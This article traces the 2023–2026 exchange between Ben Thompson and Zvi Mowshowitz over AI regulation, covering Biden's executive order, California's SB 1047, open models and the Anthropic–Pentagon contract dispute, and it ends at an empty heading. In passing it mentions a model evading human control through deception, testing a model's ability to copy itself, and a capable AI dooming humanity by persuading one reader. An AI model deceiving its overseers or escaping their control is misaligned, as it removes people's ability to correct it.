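# Ben Thompson and His AI Safety Critics: The Exchange with Zvi Mowshowitz and Others, 2023 to 2026

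## The two writers and Thompson's 2023 essay against the AI executive order

Ben Thompson and Zvi Mowshowitz are American newsletter writers who disagree about how dangerous artificial intelligence is and what governments should do about it. Thompson covers the business of technology and has argued since 2023 against early regulation of AI. Mowshowitz writes mainly about AI, thinks it could cause human extinction, and is Thompson's chief critic on the subject. Their dispute began with President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. It has since extended to a California safety bill, the free release of powerful models, a fight between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, and calls in 2026 to slow AI development.

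Thompson has written the newsletter Stratechery since 2013. In *About*, he describes its subject as the strategy and business side of technology and media, and says its subscribers, in more than 85 countries, include executives and venture capitalists. John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, introduced him in *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison on the Cheeky Pint* as the writer of the newsletter that "everyone in tech reads". Thompson once worked at Microsoft. He holds no shares in individual companies he writes about and does no consulting, which matters because much of his case concerns other people's motives. In 2023 he saw AI as the most exciting new technology in years, with uses nobody could yet foresee, and he expected the big technology companies to profit first.

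Mowshowitz, a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, writes Don't Worry About the Vase, which is free to read. He usually publishes five posts a week, including a long survey of AI news, and covers what the models are good for as well as what might go wrong. He is one of the safety writers, commentators who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and who argue publicly for precautions, though they disagree about which ones. Their central worry is existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. In September 2025, Mowshowitz put the chance of such an outcome from AI at about 70 percent.

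Three other terms recur in the dispute. An open model, which Thompson often calls "open source", is one whose weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download, run and modify. Developers can build on an open model without asking its maker, but its maker cannot take it back, and users can strip out its safeguards. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. Lawmakers like these thresholds because developers know roughly how much computation a model will need before anyone knows what it can do. Regulatory capture happens when established companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. For example, a required filing that occupies five lawyers is a serious expense for a company of twenty people but not for Google.

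### What the order required

The official text is the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Much of it concerns privacy, civil rights, jobs and the government's own use of AI. The duties on developers of the most capable models are in section 4.2, where Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national defence, to have the Secretary of Commerce demand information from them. A company that was training such a model, or intended to, had to report:

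- its current and planned training, and how it protected that work from intruders;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
- how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

Until the government wrote guidance for those tests, companies had to hand over the results of any they had already run on certain dangers, including biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws, and a model's ability to copy itself.

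The duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. The Secretary of Commerce could change all these thresholds. Companies below them did not have to report anything under this section, which also did not require larger developers to get permission before training or releasing a model.

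Biden's executive order defined the models it targeted by their capabilities. They had to pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for instance by making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical or biological weapons, by automating powerful cyberattacks, or by evading human control through deception. The order imposed no requirements on open models, but called for a public consultation and a report within 270 days.

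President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among the 78 actions he cancelled at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued in 2026, contains tasks similar to some in the revoked order.

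### Gates, Jobs and the unknown future

Thompson answered the order within the week in the Stratechery essay *Attenuating Innovation (AI)*, which he drew on again in 2026. He opens with Bill Gates's 2019 claim that Microsoft failed in mobile phones because the American antitrust case distracted it, making it three months late with a crucial release. Thompson calls this "bullshit". Microsoft had a mobile operating system in 2000, eight years before the first Android device. Thompson thinks it failed because Gates saw the phone as an accessory to the PC, so Windows Mobile had a Start button and looked like a small version of Windows.

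He then describes a 2007 conference, held a few months after Apple announced the iPhone, where the journalist Walt Mossberg asked Gates and Steve Jobs what a pocket device would do in five years. Gates said it might take on the functions of a navigation device, a wallet and a camera, but thought people would still want another device with a bigger screen. Jobs said "I don't know," explaining that five years earlier he would not have thought of putting maps on a phone. He said that people constantly invent things and that the art lies in choosing what to keep, which he called "the editing function". Five years later, smartphones were outselling PCs by about two to one.

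Thompson concludes from this that the way to get innovation is to accept that the future is unknown, expect people to invent uses as well as devices, and leave the editing until after the invention. He argues that Biden did the reverse by assuming that AI was dangerous and writing rules for a technology whose uses had not yet appeared. Thompson allows "a role for oversight and regulation", but calls it a blunt instrument, best applied afterwards, "like an editor".

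The analogy is partly sound. Gates's guesses about features were mostly right and he still misjudged the market, which is a fair warning to officials who rely on predictions of how a technology will be used. A government's mistake is also harder to escape than a company's, since customers could leave Microsoft for Apple. But Jobs was talking about what a company puts in its own product, and a company that chooses badly can choose again the next year. Thompson applies the idea to public safety without asking whether every harm from AI would leave time to correct a mistake.

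Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had tweeted in celebration of a bill to regulate the largest technology companies. Thompson responds by listing the largest companies of 1991, when IBM was the only technology company in the top ten. The industry later grew with almost no major regulation. He says he is not claiming that the absence of rules caused this growth, but he doubts that more rules would have increased it.

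### Harms already on the Internet

Thompson addresses the dangers themselves in half a sentence, arguing that many of the harms listed in the order, such as making bombs, making dangerous chemicals and carrying out cyberattacks, were already easy to cause using the Internet in 2023.

This was a reasonable description of chatbots in 2023, and it is at least a testable claim. But it does not quite address the definition in the Federal Register text. Biden's order covers a model that *substantially lowers* the barrier for non-experts, so a model that only repeated what a search engine could find would fall outside that part of the definition. Thompson also passes over the definition's third example, a model that evades human control by deceiving people, which no website does.

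He also complains that Biden gave AI's benefits only "the briefest of hand waves". That is too strong, because the order has a whole section on innovation and competition, beginning with easier visas for AI researchers, and its guiding principles include support for small developers.

### Who signed the extinction statement

The essay's sharpest argument is about motive. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, had told Thompson in an interview that Washington took AI seriously because of ChatGPT and the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement, a single sentence from May 2023, called for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Thompson reasons that if Gates was an unreliable witness about his own failure, one should look just as hard at the interests of the people who signed the statement, so he counts them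 by company.

| Company | Signatories | Thompson's account of its position in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30, including chief executive Sam Altman | In the lead, with real revenue from ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | 15, including chief executive Dario Amodei | Second, with deals with Google and Amazon |
| Google | 81, including Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis | Great products, but slow to release them, so caution suits it |
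| Microsoft | 7, including chief technology officer Kevin Scott | Earning money from AI without controlling its own models |
| Meta | 2 low-level employees | Has its own models and has gradually opened them |
| Apple, Amazon | None | Waiting for the market to come to them |

*Source: Stratechery.*

Thompson infers that the early winners were raising the alarm because regulation would lock in their lead. He calls this reading "ultra-cynical" himself, and he asks the reader to grant its premise that regulation protects incumbents. He also points out that the worried executives had kept building the technology. By the end of the essay he drops the hedges and describes the order as the product of some of the most cynical attempts at regulatory capture the industry has seen.

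The count shows that the companies with the most to lose from open competition supplied many signatures, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) confirms that Meta's leaders did not sign. But the totals follow market position only loosely. Google has by far the most signatures, nearly three times OpenAI's number, and Thompson does not adjust for its far larger staff. He also has to explain the two companies differently, saying that OpenAI signs because it is ahead and Google because it is slow. A theory that allows both explanations would also have fit most other results.

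The bigger difficulty is that Thompson did not count the signatories who had no AI lead to protect. The first two names on the statement are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, university professors who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The press release also lists people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. A longer copy of the Center for AI Safety list, from 2024, includes Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Some signatories stood to lose from rules that favoured incumbents, including the head of Stability AI, a start-up known for open models, and two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's new AI company. Bill Gates also signed, which Thompson does not mention even though he builds his essay around Gates.

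Self-interest therefore cannot explain the statement as a whole, though it may still have motivated Altman or Amodei. The statement also proposed no regulation. Thompson does not try to trace any clause of the order to a company that asked for it, which he would need to do to show regulatory capture.

### What Thompson takes from Sinofsky

Thompson refers his readers to Steven Sinofsky, who once ran Windows at Microsoft and now writes a newsletter, for the detailed case against the order. He quotes Sinofsky's description of the order as a committee document that pushes the limits of what the government can do "legally to slow innovation", and says he fully endorses the conclusion.

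Hardcore Software's *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* explains how regulatory capture would work, which Thompson mostly assumes. Sinofsky imagines regulators in the early days of databases capping database size for everyone but IBM, with IBM helping to write the rules. He counts 29 senior officials with some part in overseeing AI under the order, and says only the largest companies could deal with them all. He finds the compute thresholds absurd because, he says, every programmer has had to rebuild a system after someone wrote a fixed limit into it. He writes that he has "no idea" where the numbers came from, and guesses that people testifying before Congress picked figures that would not get in their own way. Thompson's main authority therefore offers only a guess on the point where evidence of capture would matter most.

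Sinofsky concludes, in a passage Thompson quotes at length, that AI had "no in-market products, and that means no in-market problems" to regulate, though a few lines earlier he refers to AI products that had been on the market for less than a year. His complaint about procedure is sounder. He argues that anyone who believes the danger is real should persuade Congress, because one president can undo another's orders on his first day, as Trump did fourteen months later.

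### "Registered and approved"

The order's text contradicts one of Thompson's claims about it. He writes that models can exceed the order's size limits "if you are registered and approved", a process he says favors large established companies.

"Registered" is a loose but fair word for the duty to report, but "approved" is wrong because no official had to approve a model of any size. Thompson wrote as if an approval requirement already existed, and his argument depends on it. An approval system can shut a newcomer out of the market, whereas this reporting duty required only paperwork, and only from companies training on a scale that very few could afford in 2023. Thompson could have argued instead that approval would come later, since Biden also asked the Department of Homeland Security for recommendations on regulating models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction.

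### The safety arguments in the essay

Thompson addresses only one safety argument on its merits, the misuse of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, and he answers it with the comparison with the Internet. He mentions the fear of lost jobs, and replies that the spreadsheet threatened bookkeepers but then opened up new industries. He mentions extinction only as something interested parties talk about, and he refers to "imagined harms". Near the end he borrows the shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that people in AI use as a joke about how alien language models are. He says the real monster is a society too sclerotic to build anything.

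Thompson does not discuss the two main questions for safety writers. The first is whether people could keep control of systems more capable than themselves. The order names loss of control as one of its concerns. The second is what regulating "after the invention" would mean if the first serious failure were irreversible.

Sinofsky ends his essay by recommending Zvi Mowshowitz's "On the Executive Order" to readers who want another detailed, section-by-section view of the order.

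## Mowshowitz's replies on the executive order, SB 1047 and open models, 2023 to 2025

Mowshowitz spent Halloween 2023 reading all of Biden's executive order. In *On the Executive Order* (2023), the guide that Sinofsky recommends, he concludes that the order "mostly demands a lot of reports". He then wrote a second post answering others' reactions, and within days he replied to Thompson by name.

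### The reply to "Attenuating Innovation"

Mowshowitz replies in one short paragraph of *AI 36 in the Background* (2023), an issue of his weekly survey. He first picks out Gregory Allen's remarks on how the extinction statement had affected Washington, then describes most of the essay as a mixture of three positions: that all regulation is bad, that all concern about AI safety is a cover for regulatory capture, and that nobody needs to take precautions because nobody can know the future.

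Mowshowitz labels these arguments without answering them. The first two labels are exaggerated, since Thompson allows for some oversight and directs his charge of regulatory capture at companies. The last is the fairest, because Thompson says very little about the harm that waiting might do.

Mowshowitz says he put further details in *Reactions to the Executive Order* (2023) "out of respect for the source". He makes his general case in that post. The arguments that follow are his answers to other critics of the order who shared Thompson's objections, not to Thompson's own wording.

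### Reports and the rules that might follow them

Mowshowitz's main complaint is that the critics were objecting to things Biden's order did not contain. A Forbes columnist had accused the White House of regulating first and asking questions later. Mowshowitz responds that asking questions is almost all the government does under the order. He challenges anyone to name a hard part of the reporting duty. He thinks the developer of a large but obviously safe model could comply by more or less writing down how much computation it was using, in which data centre and with which standard tests. A company releasing an open model could answer the question about protecting its weights with an email saying that it had posted them online. He also quotes a Midjourney employee as saying that one report is nothing to a company spending $50 million on a training run.

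Some advocates of openness read the order much the same way. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noted that it contained no licensing requirement and that its reporting threshold was well above any open project so far, and they judged it good news for openness on balance. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond pointed out that no company had yet trained a model with 10^26 operations, and that the threshold might not affect anyone until after 2025. It is therefore hard to see how the order itself could have protected incumbents, as Thompson said it would.

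Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, agreed that the executive order was not yet stifling start-ups, but he expected reporting requirements to become more burdensome over time, as they tend to. Mowshowitz says slippery-slope arguments like this are "usually valid" and are the correct reason to worry about the order. He thinks rules that grew little by little are strangling much of modern life, and he would gladly join the critics on almost any other subject. He makes an exception for AI because he thinks it could kill everyone. He considers it possible that the reports will become an undue burden, but does not expect it.

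He also wants much of what the critics fear. "Ultimately, yes, the ability to interfere with AI capabilities is the point," he writes, because he expects that governments will eventually have to impose costly safety requirements or forbid some models. One critic complained that the order treated large models as guilty until proven innocent. Mowshowitz calls this description of the order "pure fiction", but he hopes the law will treat them that way in a few years. He would also favour a ban on large open models if the order one day led to one.

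These passages support an important part of Thompson's fear. He was wrong to write that companies already needed approval, but one of the order's best-informed defenders was hoping for something close to it. Readers of Don't Worry About the Vase noticed this, and one told Mowshowitz that he had greatly underestimated the risk of expansion: "It's a guarantee." Another argued that opponents were right to start a huge political fight over a few reports, since safety advocates also object to AI before it becomes dangerous. A commenter on the reactions post thought the order mattered most for its vocabulary, because once official documents define model weights and compute thresholds, the next rule about them is much easier to write.

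The next federal rule has so far gone the other way. Trump revoked the order, and a later one he issued includes a clause stating that it does not authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. The article also argues that the later order builds much of what a licensing system would need, namely a government benchmark for telling when a model has become dangerous. This doesn't settle who was right about the slope, because an opponent of the original order won the next election and revoked it before anyone could see where it would lead.

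### Who wanted the order

A week after his reply to Thompson, Mowshowitz sorted the objections to the order into three stories in *AI 37 Moving Too Fast* (2023). In the strangling story, regulation does to AI what it has done to other industries. In the prematurity story, officials act before anyone knows what the technology will be like and lock in bad decisions that help incumbents. He considers both reasonable and says that if he did not share these concerns he would want to go much faster. In the capture story, the warnings about AI are themselves a scheme by OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and perhaps Anthropic. Mowshowitz says this has never made much sense and that his own experience strongly contradicts it.

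Thompson makes two of these arguments in one essay. His pages on Gates and Jobs are about regulating too early, so Mowshowitz grants that they describe a real downside. Thompson's count of signatories is meant to show regulatory capture, and the two disagree there on a question of fact.

Mowshowitz's best evidence concerns Bruce Reed, the official in charge of Biden's AI policy. A Politico profile portrayed Reed as deeply worried about the power of the big technology companies, and Mowshowitz remembers him backing earlier proposals that were very hostile to them. Reed is therefore unlikely to have been acting for Google. Mowshowitz also notes that Barack Obama seems to have helped shape the order behind the scenes, and that Bindu Reddy, who heads an AI start-up and opposed the order, thought that "if anything, this isn't good for OpenAI". Mowshowitz is "rather confident" that Sam Altman did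 not put the compute threshold in place, though he gives no reason.

This is decent evidence of what the White House intended, but weaker evidence of what the order would do. Officials who dislike large companies can still write rules that help them, and Mowshowitz himself says this happens a lot. He also assumes that Google and Microsoft were trying to tilt the rules in their favour. Thompson has not changed his position either. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* (2026), he describes Dario Amodei and Anthropic as "major drivers" of the order, again without naming a clause they asked for. Drafts and meeting records could show who influenced which parts of the order, but neither writer cites any.

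### Models or applications

Several engineers argued that week that governments should regulate applications of AI, such as medical software or self-driving cars, and leave the underlying models alone. This was a more specific version of Thompson's advice to leave the editing until after the invention. Ng argued for it, as did Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia. Fan gave the example of a gun mounted on a robot dog and guided by a small image-recognition model and a program that sorts people by ethnicity. The models would need a tiny fraction of the computation used for a chatbot, so a compute threshold would not cover them.

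Mowshowitz's most practical answer in *Reactions to the Executive Order* concerns open models. Once a developer has released a model's weights, he argues, people will do everything that the model can be used or modified to do, and prohibitions will not stop them. To control applications anyway, a government would have to monitor what people typed into every sufficiently general model, which he considers far more intrusive than monitoring the few places with enough computing power to train one. He also points out that the order's critics had overlooked how much of it already dealt with applications. Section 4.2, on the most capable models, was the exception.

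His other answer depends on how powerful AI becomes. He believes that a sufficiently capable system would be dangerous by existing, whatever its owner's intended use, and that it would need only the ability to send text to one human reader to "doom us". Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will not accept this, and Mowshowitz does not try to prove it in the post.

The point about open models does not depend on that assumption. It holds for any model capable of serious harm and exposes a gap in the proposal to regulate applications. It is much less persuasive for closed models, whose owners can see how customers use them and cut off access. Mowshowitz does not reply directly to Fan's robot dog. Laws against murder already cover it, and it can shoot only people nearby, so it is a poor guide to harms on the scale he has in mind. But the example does show that compute does not measure danger in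 general. At best, compute indicates how capable a general-purpose model is likely to be.

Ng objected that "today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch", so a fixed threshold would eventually catch small companies. Mowshowitz accepts that the threshold would apply to more and more developers, but he doubts that raising it would be safe, because better algorithms mean 10^26 operations will produce a more capable model each year. The government might even need to lower it. His position is consistent, but it gives the critics more reason to worry. Paul Graham, a founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, said the approach led at an exponential rate towards government regulation of private individuals' computing. Mowshowitz agrees that the order lays groundwork for limits on computing power. He says he too would love a better option, but very smart people have searched and found nothing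 else that could plausibly hold back systems that would kill everyone.

### SB 1047

A safety rule, unlike a reporting rule, has to settle whether someone who modifies an open model must test it again. The journalist Timothy Lee raised this question after the order. Mowshowitz replied in *AI 37 Moving Too Fast* that the only valid safety test of an open model covers every modification that is not too expensive, since the developer is in effect releasing all of them. He had already suggested that the original test should cover any fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, that used up to 1 percent of the original computation.

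In 2024, California's legislators considered SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, protect the weights from theft, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. Above all, they would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or cyberattacks on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harms.

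A developer was also responsible for other people's modified versions of its model, unless someone fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Whoever did that fine-tuning became the responsible developer instead. That amount is about 30 percent of the computation used to train a model just over the main threshold, far more than the 1 percent Mowshowitz had suggested. The shutdown duty was less strict for open models because it did not apply to copies outside the developer's control.

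The state Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly passed an amended version in August by roughly three to one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it applied regardless of whether a model was deployed in a high-risk setting. Newsom, whose state was home to most of the leading companies, had accepted the argument for regulating applications.

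Mowshowitz supported the bill and thought that any model it stopped should have been stopped. That follows if the bill stops only dangerous models, but a developer might also hold back a harmless model because it could not show that the model was safe, or feared a lawsuit over what a stranger did with a modified copy. He had faced a version of this problem the year before, when the investor Marc Andreessen, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and others signed an open letter against the executive order's treatment of open models. They warned that only a handful of big companies could satisfy rules requiring proof of safety. "Huge if true," Mowshowitz replied. He argued that if only large companies with closed models can show that a dangerous technology is safe, society must choose between letting only them build it and letting nobody build it. He thought there were excellent arguments for letting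 nobody build it, and he would not consider letting everyone build it without proof.

That answer shows how much he would give up and makes regulatory capture an odd description of what he wants. The companies' behaviour over SB 1047 also fits the theory badly. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic obtained amendments and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

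The bill was still better evidence for Thompson's slippery-slope argument than anything in the order. The order set 10^26 operations as the threshold for a reporting requirement, and within a year the bill used the same figure for a legal duty of care. Yet when Thompson looked back at AI policy in *Anthropic and Alignment*, he singled out the order as "very misguided" and did not mention SB 1047.

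### Thompson's case for open models

Thompson makes his fullest argument for open models in the same 2026 essay. He directs it at Amodei, whom he accuses of failing to think about how the rest of the world will react. He makes three claims and acknowledges that there is "certainly room for disagreement" about them.

Thompson begins by arguing in Stratechery that if all AI systems were closed, their owners would hold unimaginable power, and he suspects Amodei of wanting it for himself. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, Mowshowitz weighs the risks of one party controlling the most advanced AI against the risks of many parties controlling it. He expects the second situation to be fatal if the systems are powerful enough. In 2023 he wrote that if people raced to build superintelligence and gave it to everyone at once, there would very probably be no humans left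 soon afterwards. The two men therefore differ mainly over what the technology will become. If AI stays controllable, Thompson is right that spreading it out protects people from its owners. But he also says that he would "at a minimum" prefer that the US government hold this power rather than Amodei, which is hard to reconcile with his enthusiasm for open models, since they give every other government the same capabilities.

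Thompson's next claim is that a limited number of responsible stewards cannot guarantee safety, because the incentives for others to build models are too strong. Later events have supported this claim. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that came close to o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time. Thompson wrote in his "DeepSeek FAQ" that month that American companies had put their energy into lobbying for a government-enforced moat, and that DeepSeek had destroyed it.

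Mowshowitz wants laws because he would not rely on the restraint of a few companies either. But DeepSeek is a problem for the laws he had described. In 2023, Reddy had asked what would happen if a foreign company put an untested model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Mowshowitz presumed that a future testing law would make it illegal for Hugging Face to host the model. That would keep it off an American website, but anyone could still download it from a Chinese one, so a limit on dangerous open models would need other countries to enforce it too. Still, a release that is hard to prevent can do harm, and even a year's delay could give hospitals and software companies time to prepare. Thompson does not consider the benefits of such a delay.

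Thompson argues that in a world full of AI the best defence against AI will be more AI, "which means open source is ultimately safer". Narayanan and Kapoor had made a milder case in 2023. They urged governments to strengthen attackers' likely targets, such as computer networks, because they saw no hope of keeping capable AI away from bad actors. Mowshowitz thought strengthening these targets was "a great idea on the margin", but he would not give up on keeping capable AI from bad actors. He had "zero idea" how things could end well if they got unrestricted versions of the most capable models.

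A defender can use AI to find and repair a software flaw before anyone exploits it, but there is no equally quick repair for a population exposed to a new virus. In November 2023 Mowshowitz expected that an open model at the level of GPT-5, then unreleased, would pose a serious biological threat. Katie Link, who worked on biology and health at Hugging Face, had argued that information was never the main obstacle, since the laboratory work remained difficult, slow and expensive. Mowshowitz did not dispute her account of the laboratory, but answered that extra precautions were worth taking.

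Thompson's claim is also missing a step. If AI is the best defence against AI, hospitals, banks and governments need good models, but they can rent closed ones. Open models would add to their protection if closed ones were too expensive or their owners refused to supply them. But attackers could use open models too, and a company that learns after release that its model has helped attackers more than defenders can withdraw a closed model but not an open one. Thompson's advice to regulate after the invention is therefore hardest to follow for open models, the kind he most wants to protect.

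## The Pentagon dispute of March 2026: Thompson's argument from power and the replies

Thompson's three claims about open models take up only a few lines of *Anthropic and Alignment*. Most of the essay is about a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and what a government will do to a company that tries to limit the government's use of AI. Mowshowitz decided to stop paying for Stratechery because of the essay, and another safety writer, Rob Wiblin, wrote a long reply to it.

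### Two limits on the use of Claude

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and its model Claude was one of the few frontier models available for classified work. The company ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no person involved. In a statement that Thompson quotes at length in Stratechery, Amodei says autonomous weapons may one day be critical to national defence, but today's models are too unreliable to run them. He objects to mass surveillance on principle, and thinks the law has not caught up with it. Government agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

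The Pentagon said it would deal only with companies that allowed "any lawful use", which would include any surveillance of this kind that was still legal. It threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would bar its products from defence contracting, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to drop the limits. Biden had used the same law in 2023 to demand safety reports. Amodei refused to drop the limits and pointed out that one threat implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

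On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the designation, which the government had previously used only against foreign adversaries. Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that evening.

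Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. So far it has won one case and lost the other. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). The judge called the government's record of its reasons "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

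The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. The majority held that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider keeping Claude in its systems a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

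### The argument from power

Thompson published his essay just after the weekend of the designation, when the United States had also attacked Iran. He starts with Iran, and his argument in Stratechery runs roughly as follows:

1. A law works only where someone can enforce it. Nobody can enforce international law against a powerful state, so in practice the strongest states decide who is right.
2. Some weapons limit what even the strongest state can do. The United States can bomb Iran, but it cannot safely bomb North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.
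3. Amodei puts AI in this class. In January he compared selling advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".
4. If he is right, a company that builds AI and dictates how the military may use it is creating a power base that could rival the military itself. No government will tolerate that.

Thompson concludes that unless Anthropic accepts "a subservient position" and leaves decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the President, the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

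Thompson distinguishes his argument from Palmer Luckey's argument about democracy. Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, holds that even simple-looking contract limits require judgements about what counts as autonomous or defensive, and that leaders whom voters can dismiss should make those judgements. Thompson agrees with him, but calls his own case "much more basic and brutal".

Thompson also concedes much to the other side. He has "tremendous discomfort" about AI surveillance, because much of Americans' privacy has depended on how much work it took to watch them, and AI removes that work. He wants new laws and stronger oversight to address this. He does not want Anthropic destroyed and would like it to be an American AI champion, although he distrusts Amodei's judgement on national security and AI. He calls the designation "an extreme measure" and thinks Hegseth's ban on all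 business with Anthropic went beyond the law. He says current models are obviously not powerful enough to rival the military, so his argument is about where AI is heading.

Thompson's inference from Iran to Anthropic is weaker than he suggests. He says international law fails because it has no enforcer, but American law has courts, and the government usually obeys them. Thompson himself relies on this when he says that, "fortunately for the company", the statute limits what Hegseth can do. He also treats the United States as a single actor, but Congress had not voted to require Anthropic to allow these uses, so Amodei was rejecting the executive branch's terms for a contract. These objections don't refute the prediction that officials will retaliate against a company they see as a rival. But they leave open whether the courts will allow the retaliation, and the two courts have so far given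 different answers.

### Wiblin on predicting and accepting

Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, recorded his reply on 25 March. He has argued for government oversight of frontier AI for years, and he calls Thompson's essay the most influential version of the charge that Anthropic was naive to resist the Pentagon.

He accepts that Thompson may be largely right about how powerful people behave, but objects that Thompson moves from describing this behavior to prescribing what everyone else should accept. He says it is easy to confuse predictable actions with acceptable ones, and dangerous to stop objecting to unlawful acts because they come from the powerful and surprise nobody. He is also not sure that resistance is pointless. Legal analysts gave Anthropic a good chance in court, and a victory would help protect the whole industry from the same treatment.

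Wiblin then tests whether the motive Thompson describes fits what the government did. If officials had concluded that private companies were building something like nuclear weapons, he would expect them to:

- deal with the whole industry, since OpenAI and xAI would be no safer for having offered looser contract terms;
- stop incompetent companies from building such systems, and keep the designs from leaking to China;
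- ask Congress for legislation;
- try to keep AI researchers on their side.

He sees none of this, and says much of it runs against the administration's policy. Instead, he sees a government punishing one company over a contract, when that company had done the most to work with the government and warn it about this danger.

This is a good test, though Thompson can partly answer the point about singling out Anthropic. He describes Anthropic as "expressly seeking to assert independence from U.S. control", whereas OpenAI had just made a deal, so a government concerned with obedience had less reason to attack OpenAI. A ruler who wants to deter rivals may also make an example of one. The lack of legislation is harder for Thompson to explain, because a government that feared the technology itself would also worry about what an obedient company might build or lose to thieves. The San Francisco judge's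 finding of retaliation fits either account, because Thompson and Wiblin agree that the government was punishing Anthropic. They disagree about whether it did so because of how powerful AI might become.

Wiblin also agrees with more of Thompson's essay than his criticism suggests. He thinks the general arguments that transformative AI could justify government intervention "probably make sense", and he considers Thompson sincere. In response to Luckey's argument, he grants that the Pentagon might reasonably prefer suppliers without moral qualms and could have ended the contract for that reason. Thompson comes close to the same view when he suggests that the standoff was "ending as it should", with another company's models replacing Claude.

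But Wiblin denies that setting conditions is undemocratic. He says Anthropic's contract did not let it suddenly cut the military off, and that the Pentagon had since accepted the same termination terms from OpenAI. He adds that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome limits that would bind a less scrupulous successor. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which nearly twice as many Americans supported companies restricting military use of their AI as said the military should use it however it wants. The poll is a fair reply to anyone who claims to speak for the public, but it doesn't show who should write the restrictions. Wiblin's better point is that a state that can force people to work on projects they oppose is acting like China or North Korea.

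### The charge of hypocrisy

After years of asking for government control of AI, safety writers were defending a company against the government in March. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that everyone who had favoured government control of AI "is now opposed to government control of AI".

Wiblin replies that this reduces many different questions to whether one wants more government or less. Someone who supports a law letting a fire chief close streets for public safety can still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes. He acknowledges that the process a person thinks best can produce a decision that person opposes. Someone can believe that cities should control zoning, for example, and still oppose a mayor who blocks all new housing. Wiblin does not consider it hypocritical to weigh the process against the decision. Mowshowitz drew much the same distinction between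 requiring a company to disclose and follow its own safety rules and threatening to ruin it unless it lets the government use its property without restriction.

A more serious version of the charge is that officials will abuse any power over AI that safety writers give them. According to Mowshowitz, Dwarkesh Patel, who also discussed Thompson's nuclear argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March, used this argument to oppose any regulation of AI. Mowshowitz replied that if neither governments nor companies may hold such authority, nobody can steer AI development, which leaves the unchecked competition that he expects to be fatal. In his favour, the Pentagon did not need any of the AI rules that safety writers had asked for, because the designation that the appeals court upheld rests on a procurement law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. But the dispute is a warning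 about who might one day administer the much stronger powers Mowshowitz wants.

### Whether the essay describes or recommends

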